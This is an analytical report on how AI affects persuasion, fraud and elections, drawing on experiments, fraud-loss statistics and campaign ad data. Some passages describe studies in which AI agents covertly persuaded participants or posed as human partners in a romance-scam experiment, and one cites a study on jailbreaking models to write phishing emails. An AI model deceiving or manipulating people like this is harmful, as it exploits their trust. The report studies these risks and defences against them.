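### From one conversation to a whole population

A rough estimate of the effect on a whole population multiplies three quantities:

average shift = exposure × effect per exposed person × persistence

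Suppose 5% of a population has one openly persuasive conversation. If it moves them by 21 percentage points and 14% of that effect lasts, the average shift is:

0.05 × 21 × 0.14 ≈ 0.15 percentage points

That is about 15 people in every 10,000. Changing one input at a time shows how much depends on each.

| Exposure | Effect per exposed person (points) | Persistence | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
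| 5% | 21 | 14% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 21 | 14% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 42 | 14% | 0.29 |
| 5% | 21 | 40% | 0.42 |

The inputs come from different studies. The 21 points come from Americans who discussed basic income and answered a yes/no question. The 14% comes from the 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, who asked British participants about ten other policies on a 100-point scale. The margin of error on the 14% alone would put the result anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.27 points. The 5% is an assumption. For comparison, politics or social issues came up in about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, though that is a share of conversations rather than people.

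The example probably overstates what a one-sided campaign could achieve. Velez and colleagues had the chatbot argue against each person's existing view, so everyone except those who began neutral had a view to abandon. A campaign for basic income would talk to many people who already supported basic income, and those conversations couldn't win new supporters.

The effect used in the formula must also match the kind of exposure. For covert remarks, the 1-point average effect and the 51-point difference in exposure to the assigned argument imply an effect of about 2 points per exposed person, although the 1-point estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Using 21 points for people who saw only a passing remark would greatly exaggerate the result.

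### Do laboratory studies overstate or understate the risk?

Experiments may overstate how persuasive AI is in ordinary life because researchers pay participants to discuss a given subject and keep going. At home, people choose the subject, ignore remarks that don't interest them and close the window when they get bored. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the long conversations in which their AI was most persuasive are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. People who do raise politics with a chatbot may also be the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

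The opposing argument is that an experiment usually involves a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, while a real assistant may know about someone's job, family and worries, and may have given them good advice for months before it says anything misleading. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), users rated a chatbot as slightly more competent with each session, whether or not it personalised its replies. Greater confidence in a chatbot could make its arguments more persuasive, but competence ratings alone don't show this.

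Participants in the basic-income experiment had some of this familiarity. Their trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first four weeks. The covert effect was larger among those who trusted it (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 among the others), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys also showed no clear increase in the effect over the eight weeks.

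The evidence therefore suggests that laboratory studies overstate the risk of covert political persuasion by a general-purpose assistant. The evidence for overstatement is weaker when people ask for advice, because they raise the subject themselves and may act on the answer immediately. A long-running experiment in which people seek advice for themselves and make choices that cost them real money would better test whether familiarity makes a chatbot more persuasive.

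## What do these trends imply for fraud?

AI lowers the cost of the conversations that scams depend on, and in small experiments it also makes them more successful. It does much less to help criminals collect and hide the money. Reported fraud losses are rising fast, but official figures can't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

### Where AI helps in a scam

A scam built on trust usually has five stages. The criminal finds targets, makes contact, builds trust, asks for money and moves it out of reach.

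AI can make it easier to find targets by collecting what people post publicly about themselves. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that AI had written from such posts. Participants found them less suspicious than real phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a link or giving away information. The better the AI had personalised an email, the less suspicious it tended to seem (correlation −0.49). Personal information may matter more in fraud than in political persuasion, where it helped chatbots very little. A fraudulent email usually has to look as if the sender has a reason to write, which a good political argument can do without.

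Contacting potential victims was cheap long before AI, since sending another thousand emails costs almost nothing. AI mainly saves the work of writing and translating. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking victims. Workers used ChatGPT to write to people in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French.

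Building trust takes far more labour. In a romance-baiting scam, workers send friendly or romantic messages for weeks or months, then steer the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, so AI could save the most labour at this stage. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. None reported that AI handled the whole trust-building stage. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Model prices have fallen a lot since then, so that may no longer be true.

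Impersonation can make a criminal's request for money more believable. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reports that some of the costliest impersonation scams start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades people to move their money to "protect" it. A cloned voice could make such an alert more convincing when it comes by phone. The scam compounds already routinely use short video calls with a swapped face.

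But many requests work without any of this. In the polling company Gallup's survey *United States of Scams* (2026), a woman describes how her father was about to pay his staff when someone posing as an employee emailed him and asked him to send the wages to a different account. He was busy and did it immediately.

AI helps least at the last stage of a fraud. Criminals need bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets to receive the money and people to launder it, and better conversation with the target doesn't provide these. Fake investment websites were already cheap before AI could build them. One trafficking victim who had heard from a team leader how easy they were to get said a copy cost a little over $200 online.

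### Phishing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) compared four kinds of phishing email on 101 people. The study's AI system gathered information about each target and wrote the email without human help.

| Email | Share of people who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
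| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

The AI did no better than the experts, so its advantage was automating work they did by hand. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the AI's emails could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

A later trial with older people found much lower rates. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link, or about one for every 22 emails.

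The lower rate doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool or that AI got worse. These emails came from templates, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event, while the 2024 emails drew on research into each recipient. The volunteers had also agreed to join a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The trial included no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI was better or worse than a human scammer.

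A click on a phishing link may not lead to a financial loss, since the victim may still have to enter a password or approve a payment. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cautions that cheaper phishing messages are not necessarily convincing, and describes earlier findings on their persuasiveness as mixed.

Complaints about phishing have fallen while AI has made it cheaper. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 298,878 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center about phishing and related tricks in 2023, and 191,561 in 2025. People may have stopped reporting such emails, or may no longer recognise them. Victims reported losing only $216 million to phishing in 2025, compared with $8.6 billion to investment scams, but a phishing email can be the first step in a crime that the victim reports under another category.

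### A week of messages

The romance-scam study also included an experiment comparing AI with people. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks.

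On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform. Ten of the 22 participants installed it for the AI and four for the human. Participants had sent most of their messages that week to the AI, and several described it as a good listener. When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day.

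The comparison wasn't entirely fair. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some people may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their ordinary university jobs, while real scammers have months of practice. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the experiment.

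Installing a free app is also much easier than handing over savings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can build trust, but weak evidence about how much money it could take. In the compounds, senior staff still make the final request for money, because they consider it too important to leave to a junior worker or a program.

### AI on the telephone

The evidence on phone scams is thinner. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, an earlier research system that connects a language model to artificial speech and a telephone line. In controlled experiments, ViKing got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. But no published trial from 2026 seems to have compared AI callers with human scammers.

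An AI caller that is less convincing than a human can still be useful to a criminal if it is cheap enough to make up for the additional calls that fail. Live speech systems still sounded artificial to most listeners in 2025, but a criminal can also have a person speak through a cloned voice or read lines written by AI.

### When is a conversation worth having?

For a criminal who cares only about money, contacting someone is worthwhile if

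chance of success × amount taken > cost of the contact

Scammers can't know in advance who will pay, and they spend much of their effort on people who never do. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used this to explain why so many scam emails are absurd. A well-known story about a Nigerian prince makes nearly everyone delete the email. The few who answer are unusually gullible, so the scammer spends time only on people who are likely to pay. A more believable email would attract many people who would ask questions for a week and then back out.

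Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gang can send either an absurd email or a plausible one to the same million people. Each victim loses $2,000. A conversation costs the gang $40 if a person conducts it and $1 if an AI does, and the person and the AI are equally persuasive.

| | Absurd email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 200 | 10,000 |
| People who pay | 50 | 100 |
| Money taken | $100,000 | $200,000 |
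| Profit with human labour | $92,000 | −$200,000 |
| Profit with AI | $99,800 | $190,000 |

Only one in 100 people who answer the plausible email will pay, so each conversation brings in $20 on average. A conversation costs $40 with human labour, so the gang would lose money on the plausible email and should send the absurd one. If AI can hold the conversation for $1, the gang earns a good return and should switch to the plausible email, which doubles the number of victims. The switch becomes worthwhile once a conversation costs less than about $10.

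AI adds little to the profit from the absurd email, because the conversations it leads to already cost little. Most of the extra profit comes from people who cost too much to pursue before. They are more sceptical than the old victims, so advice to look out for ridiculous stories would protect them less. The gang would also talk to 9,900 people who never pay, up from 150.

The result depends on how persuasive the AI is. If it persuaded only half as many people, the plausible email would bring in $90,000 after costs, slightly less than the absurd email would with human labour. A criminal who already has a working system might then see no reason to change it.

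Scam compounds already filter their targets in much the way you would expect from Herley's argument. Workers ask early on about a person's job, family and investing experience, and drop people who have little money or keep expressing doubts. If AI took over the conversations, the compounds could keep talking to more of these people. But they would need more of the senior staff who make the final request, or would have to trust AI to make it.

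*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, found that people used language models and image generators mainly for get-rich-quick schemes and low-level fraud. These schemes earned so little per attempt that they had needed automation even before AI. A typical scheme brought in only a few hundred dollars a week, and many stopped working once too many people tried them. The gain from contacting people more cheaply can therefore disappear quickly if many criminals approach the same people.

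### What the loss figures count

American estimates of fraud losses in 2025 differ by a factor of nine.

| Source | Basis | Losses in 2025 | Involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Fraud reports from consumers and partner organisations | $15.9 billion | No figure |
| FBI | Complaints about internet crime | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Gallup | Survey of adults | $68 billion | 12% of scams |
| Consumer Federation of America | FBI figures, raised to allow for unreported crime | $148.2 billion | $6.3 billion |

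The first figure comes from the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). It is 27% higher than the 2024 figure of $12.5 billion, which comes from the same database and is given by AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The FTC attributes the growth in recent years largely to a sharp increase in the number of people who report losing $100,000 or more.

The FTC's database includes reports from the FBI, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice. The FBI's total covers only internet crime, but it also includes losses by businesses, including $3.0 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to redirect a payment.

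Both agencies miss victims who never report. Gallup avoids this problem by asking a representative sample of 5,173 adults whether a scammer had deceived them into losing money. It multiplied the share who had personally lost money by the adult population and the average loss:

0.058 × 267 million × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

The average is based on about 300 people, so a few very large losses can change it a lot. The 95% interval for the total is $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup asked each household only about its most expensive scam, which would make the estimate too low. But people may also misremember when they lost the money or how much it was.

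The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, uses the FBI's data to estimate much larger losses. Its estimates for total, cryptocurrency and AI losses are each about 7.1 times the FBI's, so it seems to have multiplied all three figures by the same number. Its $6.3 billion estimate for AI assumes that victims of AI scams are just as likely to report their losses as other victims, so it adds no new evidence about AI.

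A multiplier like this can also be much too large if it comes from the share of victims who report. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, which would give a multiplier of 7.7. But they reported only 3% of losses under $125 and 20% of losses of $2,000 or more. Suppose 90 people lose $100 each and 10 people lose $10,000 each, for a total of $109,000. If they report at those two rates, an average of 4.7 people will report losses totaling $20,270. Multiplying that by 100 ÷ 4.7 gives $431,000, about four times the true total.

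The FTC estimates that the true cost of fraud in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion, nearly three times Gallup's figure for 2025. So the uncertainty about unreported losses is much larger than the total losses anyone has linked to AI.

### Why AI's share is hard to establish

In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI (2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4% of all losses). Gallup's 12% is a share of scams, so multiplying it by $68 billion would give the losses from scams involving AI only if those scams cost as much on average as the others.

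Both figures depend on victims noticing the AI. People often can't tell a cloned voice from a real one, and they have no way to know whether ChatGPT wrote a well-written message they receive. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, where complaints that mention AI account for $632 million of the $8.6 billion in losses. Victims can also wrongly blame AI for a scam that a person carried out without it.

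Victims reported losing a little over $5 million in 2025 to widely publicized "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Reported losses to investment scams involving AI were more than 100 times as large. Some families may be too embarrassed to report a distress scam, or may not realize the voice was cloned. But distress scams would have to be far more underreported than investment scams to explain the gap.

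Even if every use of AI were detected, it would still be unclear what counts as an AI scam. The harm caused by AI is the difference between what scammers take now and what they would have taken without it, and complaint forms can't measure that. All the insiders interviewed about AI in the Southeast Asian compounds used ChatGPT at work, so nearly all the money those workers take could be counted as AI-assisted fraud, even though the compounds were stealing large sums before they had ChatGPT.

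The FBI began counting complaints involving AI only in 2025, so there isn't yet a trend to study. The 2026 figure will probably be higher, but part of any increase may come from victims and officials becoming more likely to mention AI.

Older data suggest that fraud can grow quickly without AI. According to the FTC, reported losses roughly tripled between 2020 and 2022, from about $3 billion to nearly $9 billion, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. Over the next three years losses grew more slowly, by about 80%. AI may have kept losses growing when they would otherwise have levelled off, but the totals alone don't show that it did.

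### Testing the $40 billion forecast

The consultancy Deloitte has forecast that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The starting figure is close to the $12.5 billion the FBI recorded for 2023, so the FBI's later figures are a reasonable test of the forecast.

Reaching $40 billion by 2027 requires growth of about 34% a year from 2023. The FBI's total grew by 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025, to $20.9 billion. This is slightly behind that path, so the total would now have to grow by 38% a year for two years. If growth stayed at 26%, it would reach about $33 billion in 2027.

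The forecast may therefore turn out too high, but not absurdly so. It covers all fraud, though people often quote it as a forecast of AI fraud. The FBI's total rose by $8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025, while losses in complaints mentioning AI came to $0.9 billion in 2025. Even if AI caused all of those losses, they would explain only about a tenth of the increase. Unnoticed uses of AI could account for more, but nobody knows how much.

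Extending the earlier trend, without considering AI, could have produced about as good a forecast as Deloitte's. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 44% a year. Deloitte forecast slower growth than that, even though generative AI was mostly unavailable to criminals in those years. We will therefore learn very little about AI's effect from whether losses reach $40 billion.

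### Stopping the payment

Payment checks can stop a scam however convincing the scammer was, which gives them an advantage over attempts to spot a fake voice or message. One 85-year-old who clicked a link in the phishing trial told Heiding and Lermen that he had nearly lost money to a real scam not long before, but his bank declined the transaction.

An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money before criminals can move it on. In 2025 it pursued 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion and froze $679 million, or 58%. These cases were probably easier than average, since the method depends on quick reporting and a traceable transfer. The $1.16 billion was also equal to only about 6% of all losses reported to the FBI that year.

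Criminals' need for accounts gives banks another opportunity to stop fraud. In March 2025, someone buying a property in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after receiving an email that seemed to come from a title company. The FBI got the account frozen. The account's owner was the victim of another scam, acting on instructions to send $1 million to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account, and its bank was able to recall the payment because of the earlier freeze.

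But many scams are hard for banks to recognise. An unfamiliar device or a password change may reveal that a thief has broken into an account. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) explains that these signals look normal when the victim makes the payment. Scammers can also get around the checks by using cryptocurrency, since no bank can reverse a completed transfer. Complaints involving cryptocurrency accounted for 54% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

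Checks can also reduce losses without making fraud unprofitable. In the earlier example, if banks stopped half of all payments, the gang's profit from the plausible email with AI would fall from $190,000 to $90,000. Banks would have to stop 95% of payments to reduce that profit to zero. Money launderers' fees reduce profits in the same way.

### Who pays for the loss

American banks have had limited financial reason to stop scams in which customers send the money themselves. A Senate investigation cited in the scambaiting paper found that the three largest banks behind Zelle, a money-transfer service, repaid victims of these scams only 12% of the time in 2023. In Gallup's survey, two thirds of victims got none of their money back.

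Britain has put more of the cost of this kind of fraud on banks. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most victims up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives the criminal's bank, as well as the victim's, a reason to look for scams. Banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to four working days. However, customers who expect a refund may be less careful, and refunds reduce what criminals take only if they lead banks to block more payments.

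Poor information sharing makes prevention harder. Victims in Gallup's survey reported 55% of scams to a bank but only 13% to federal authorities, so investigators may not see that customers of several banks are paying the same gang. *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (Bagdoyan, 2026), which was presented to Congress on behalf of the US Government Accountability Office, makes the case for better coordination.

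### Warnings and AI defences

Warning people who are already paying a scammer seems to help. The FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and 78% of them did not know they were being scammed. It estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. That estimate is uncertain, because some victims would have stopped paying anyway when they ran out of money or became suspicious. Even so, warning someone about a specific scam in progress is likely to be more useful than general advice to be careful.

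AI can also help detect scams. Heiding and colleagues reported in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of phishing emails, including some that had looked harmless to people, with few false alarms. But Heiding and Lermen point out that a fraudulent message can be word for word the same as an honest one. They favour systems that verify the sender, because these don't depend on how well the message is written.

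Romance scams are particularly hard to detect from their wording. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three automatic filters on 250 simulated conversations of each type. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of tax scams, which tend to contain threats and urgent demands, but none of the filters correctly identified any of the romance-baiting conversations, because the early messages were just friendly. A filter that analyzed weeks of messages together might detect a sudden turn from affection to investments, although by then the victim may already trust the scammer.

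*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tests a warning system that predicts what a phone scammer will say next. Participants watched a recorded call in a quiet room. Someone who has just had a call from a person posing as a prosecutor may be too frightened to pay attention to a prediction on a screen, so the system would also need a trial with unexpected calls.

Defenders can also use AI to waste scammers' time. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a chatbot that poses as a victim and tries to learn where the scammer wants the money sent. Banks could then block the account before a real victim pays into it. Such chatbots would also make Herley's problem worse for criminals, who would spend money talking to fake victims who never pay. But if criminals also use AI, each wasted conversation will cost them little, so defenders will probably gain more from the account numbers than from wasting scammers' time.

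## What do these trends imply for elections?

In experiments, AI can change how people feel about candidates, but there is no good evidence yet that it has changed an election result. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms spent at least $187 million on ads made or altered with AI, but there is no reliable estimate of how many votes these ads won or lost.

AI could influence voters in several ways, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others. A campaign can have a chatbot talk with voters, or it can fabricate images and video. A foreign government can run a network of fake accounts. Chatbots that people consult on their own can also repeat falsehoods that someone planted online. The best experimental evidence is on conversation, but fabricated video has attracted far more money.

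### Conversations about candidates

Most persuasion experiments are about policies, on which many people have no firm opinion. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested the harder case of candidates in national elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). They randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The table shows how far the chatbot moved people who had favoured the other candidate.

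| Election | Participants | Shift among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, 1.5 towards Donald Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of video ads tested during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because most people had already made up their minds about Trump, but the countries differed in many other ways. The chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence. In all three countries, those arguing for the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the opponent.

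The American figures are points on a 100-point preference scale, so a shift of this size would usually leave a person's vote unchanged.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chatbot conversations cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. The higher figure assumes that a $3.68 conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, which is what they found for a policy on college tuition. If the lasting effect on a choice between candidates were 1 point, each vote would cost $368. The chatbot is cheaper than ordinary campaigning only if its lasting effect is above about 3.7 points:

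$3.68 ÷ $100 ≈ 0.037

A campaign that already has voters' phone numbers could have an AI text them, which would save much of the cost of finding people to talk to, but the voters would still have to reply. More than half of campaign consultants use AI regularly, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. They could be using it for tasks like drafting emails, so this doesn't show how many campaigns let AI talk to voters.

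### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted AI ads throughout the 2026 campaign. The first two rows of the table come from its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The group's later totals appear in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) and Wright's *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere* (2026).

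| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | Not given | $137 million |
| Late October | 289 | $187 million |

Spending on promoting AI-generated ads was under $50,000 in the 2024 elections and had grown more than 3,000-fold by the 2026 midterms, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The exact multiple means little because the 2024 figure is so small. If researchers had missed just $1 million of AI ads in 2024, the true increase would still be enormous, but less than 200-fold.

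The 2026 total is also too low. The researchers found AI ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for artificial-looking images. No federal law requires a disclaimer, and 69% of the ads they had found by September didn't have one. Michael Franz, co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, says in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that the researchers catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses of AI.

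The $187 million is an estimate of what campaigns paid to run the ads, not of what they spent on AI. It is also less than 3% of the $7 billion that campaigns had spent on all advertising by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Without AI, campaigns would probably have spent much of the money on other ads. The growth therefore shows that campaigns are changing how they make ads, but not necessarily that people are seeing more political ads.

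Republican candidates and their allies paid for 82% of the AI ads and accounted for about 90% of the spending. Many of these ads were more like caricatures than forgeries. In North Carolina, state senator Michael Lee's campaign showed his opponent Jessica Bichler, a yoga teacher, with her body tied in knots. In Los Angeles, a filmmaker's video with over five million views showed the mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt as a Batman-like hero.

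### The attacks on James Talarico

Some of the most realistic ads were about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. In one from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, a computer-generated Talarico reads out social media posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier and comments "So true" on them (Express Tribune, 2026). A label in small type in a corner reads "AI-generated".

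The Trump-aligned group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads mocking Talarico within several days, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In one, he wears a dress and sings a version of "Favorite Things" (Axios, *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*, 2026).

These ads could influence voters in different ways. The committee's ad quotes Talarico's old posts accurately, so a fact-checker who looked only at the words would find nothing false. But a viewer who took it for real footage would wrongly think he had recently read the posts aloud with approval. The singing ad might not convince many people that the performance was real, but it could still make Talarico seem ridiculous. Tests of whether people can spot a deepfake therefore can't predict how much either ad would change votes.

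Talarico used the ads against his opponent, Ken Paxton. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes a reply in which Talarico walks among television sets playing the attacks and says that "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI." Andrew Cuomo also drew widespread criticism for AI ads about Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 New York mayoral race, and FiftyPlusOne suggests that such ads may backfire.

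### What a win or a loss shows

Talarico and Bichler both won, Bichler by 53% to 47%. Pratt lost in the Los Angeles primary about a month after the Batman video appeared. Wright concludes from results like these that the AI ads "clearly didn't resonate" with voters.

The results can't establish that, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the ads. Lee lost by 6 points, so the ad helped him if he would otherwise have lost by 8 and hurt him if he would otherwise have lost by 4. Few people would conclude that advertising money is useless because Talarico won despite being heavily outspent. Pro-Democratic groups and candidates accounted for only 27% of advertising spending in his race in early October and 33% later that month.

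Adding up many races doesn't solve the problem, because Republicans used AI ads far more than Democrats did and 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI ads have no effect and support Republicans in 80 races and Democrats in 20. If Democrats win 70% of the races in each group, the side with AI ads wins 24 + 14 = 38 of the 100 races. If Republicans win 70% instead, that side wins 56 + 6 = 62. The ads would appear to hurt candidates in the first case and help them in the second.

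In 2024, the Indonesian political party Golkar used AI to make a video of Suharto, the country's long-dead dictator, endorsing its candidates. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar supported, was elected president soon afterwards. His win is weak evidence that the video worked, just as Pratt's defeat is weak evidence that the Batman video failed.

Research on the 2024 elections found little sign that AI had mattered. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found almost no evidence of an effect on that year's European elections. Researchers would probably have detected an overwhelming effect, but they could easily have missed an effect of one point. False claims also spread well without AI. PolitiFact cites Trump's repeated claim that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote. By October 2024, more than half of Americans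 said they were concerned about noncitizens voting.

### What a field experiment would need

To measure the effect of AI ads, researchers would need a campaign's permission to randomly assign which ads voters see. Some voters would get an AI ad, some a conventional ad with the same message and budget, and some no ad. Comparing the AI ad with no ad would show whether it worked or backfired, and comparing it with the conventional ad would show whether using AI made any difference.

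It is difficult to measure how individual Americans vote because ballots are secret, and official records show whether someone voted but not for whom. Researchers could survey people after the election without revealing the survey's link to the campaign. They could instead assign different ads to whole areas and compare the official results, but there are far fewer areas than voters, and online videos spread across boundaries.

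The experiment would also need survey answers from about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect on the share of people voting for a candidate. Detailed surveys before the campaign could reduce that number by helping researchers predict how each person would vote anyway.

Most people won't reply to a text message from an AI, which lowers the average effect of these conversations. If one person in ten replies and the conversation moves those people by 5 points, the average effect across everyone who got the message is half a point. Detecting that effect would take about 157,000 people per group.

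Researchers could send far fewer invitations if they randomised only after people replied. Everyone would get the same invitation to chat, and those who answered would talk either about the candidate or about something unrelated. Detecting a 5-point effect would then take about 1,600 people in each group, which would require roughly 31,000 invitations in total. The reply rate would also show how much of the electorate the campaign could reach this way.

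### Front organisations and fake journalists

Covert influence operations are harder to study because their operators try to stay hidden. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian operation (The Record, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and staffed it with local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these seem to have attracted little attention.

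In both operations, AI made text cheaper to produce, but the operators got most of their reach by other means. The Iranian articles appeared in existing outlets, and the Russians had a research centre with real employees. Thousands of extra comments wouldn't help much if nobody read them, so cheaper AI might help these operations more by letting operators pose convincingly as journalists in ongoing correspondence with editors than by producing more posts.

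An official denial shows that a claim reached influential people, but not that it changed anyone's vote. Similarly, the number of republished articles measures opportunities to read the material, not how many people read it. To estimate the effect on voters, investigators would need to know how many people saw the material, how many of them were undecided, and what they would otherwise have believed.

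The disclosed cases may not be typical, because OpenAI can find only operations that use its own services, not those that run open-weight models, and it is more likely to catch careless operators. The number of disclosed operations can also rise because companies are looking harder, so it is a poor measure of how fast covert influence is growing.

### What chatbots tell voters

Only 8% of American adults, about 21 million people, said in a Pew Research Center survey that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterms. The survey result appears in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), a summary of a research meeting held days before the vote.

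At the same meeting, Jonathan Nagler of New York University reported that between 5% and 18% of the queries in two collections of chatbot conversations were political. Most people wanted facts, such as the election date, and they asked for judgments, such as whom to vote for, much less often. This limits a chatbot's opportunities to argue for a candidate but makes factual accuracy more important.

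Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and Google's AI summaries on when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible. Most of their answers were accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, with worse results in Spanish than in English or Chinese. Someone who asks four such questions, each with a 93% chance of a correct answer, has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least one wrong answer:

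1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25

This assumes that the errors are independent. A wrong registration deadline can prevent a person from voting without changing any of their opinions, so persuasion experiments would not measure this kind of harm.

Someone who wants chatbots to repeat a falsehood can publish it on many websites, hoping that developers will train models on those pages or that chatbots will find them in web searches. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on falsehoods from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers.

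*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower rate. Only 5% of the answers collected from four chatbots repeated Kremlin disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda websites. Most of these references were in answers to very specific questions with few reliable sources. The two tests used different questions, and some of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a person trying to get false content, so neither figure shows how often chatbots give ordinary voters planted falsehoods.

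A shortage of reliable sources would also help explain why chatbots do better with famous conspiracy theories, which journalists and officials have debunked many times. Mark Krass of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, asked six chatbots, including Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, hypothetical election questions. They did well at rejecting conspiracy theories. He also tested whether they could identify deepfakes and whether they would make deceptive images, such as one of a dumpster full of ballots.

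The greater danger may be a new claim about a local candidate, planted on websites a few days before the vote. Fact-checkers wouldn't have had time to write about it, so the planted pages might be the only ones a chatbot could find. Testing chatbots on old conspiracy theories wouldn't detect this weakness. Researchers could test for it safely by inventing a claim about a fictional candidate, publishing it on a few websites and asking chatbots about it every day.

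### Distrust and real footage

Even if AI changes few votes directly, it could make people doubt everything they see. Michigan Public quotes one assessment of 2024 that the "information ecosystem" had become so polluted that people "just started to give up". In survey data presented by Lia Merivaki of Washington State University, election officials worried mainly about inaccurate AI content and its effect on public trust. This evidence is reason to investigate the problem, but it doesn't measure how much trust people have lost because of AI.

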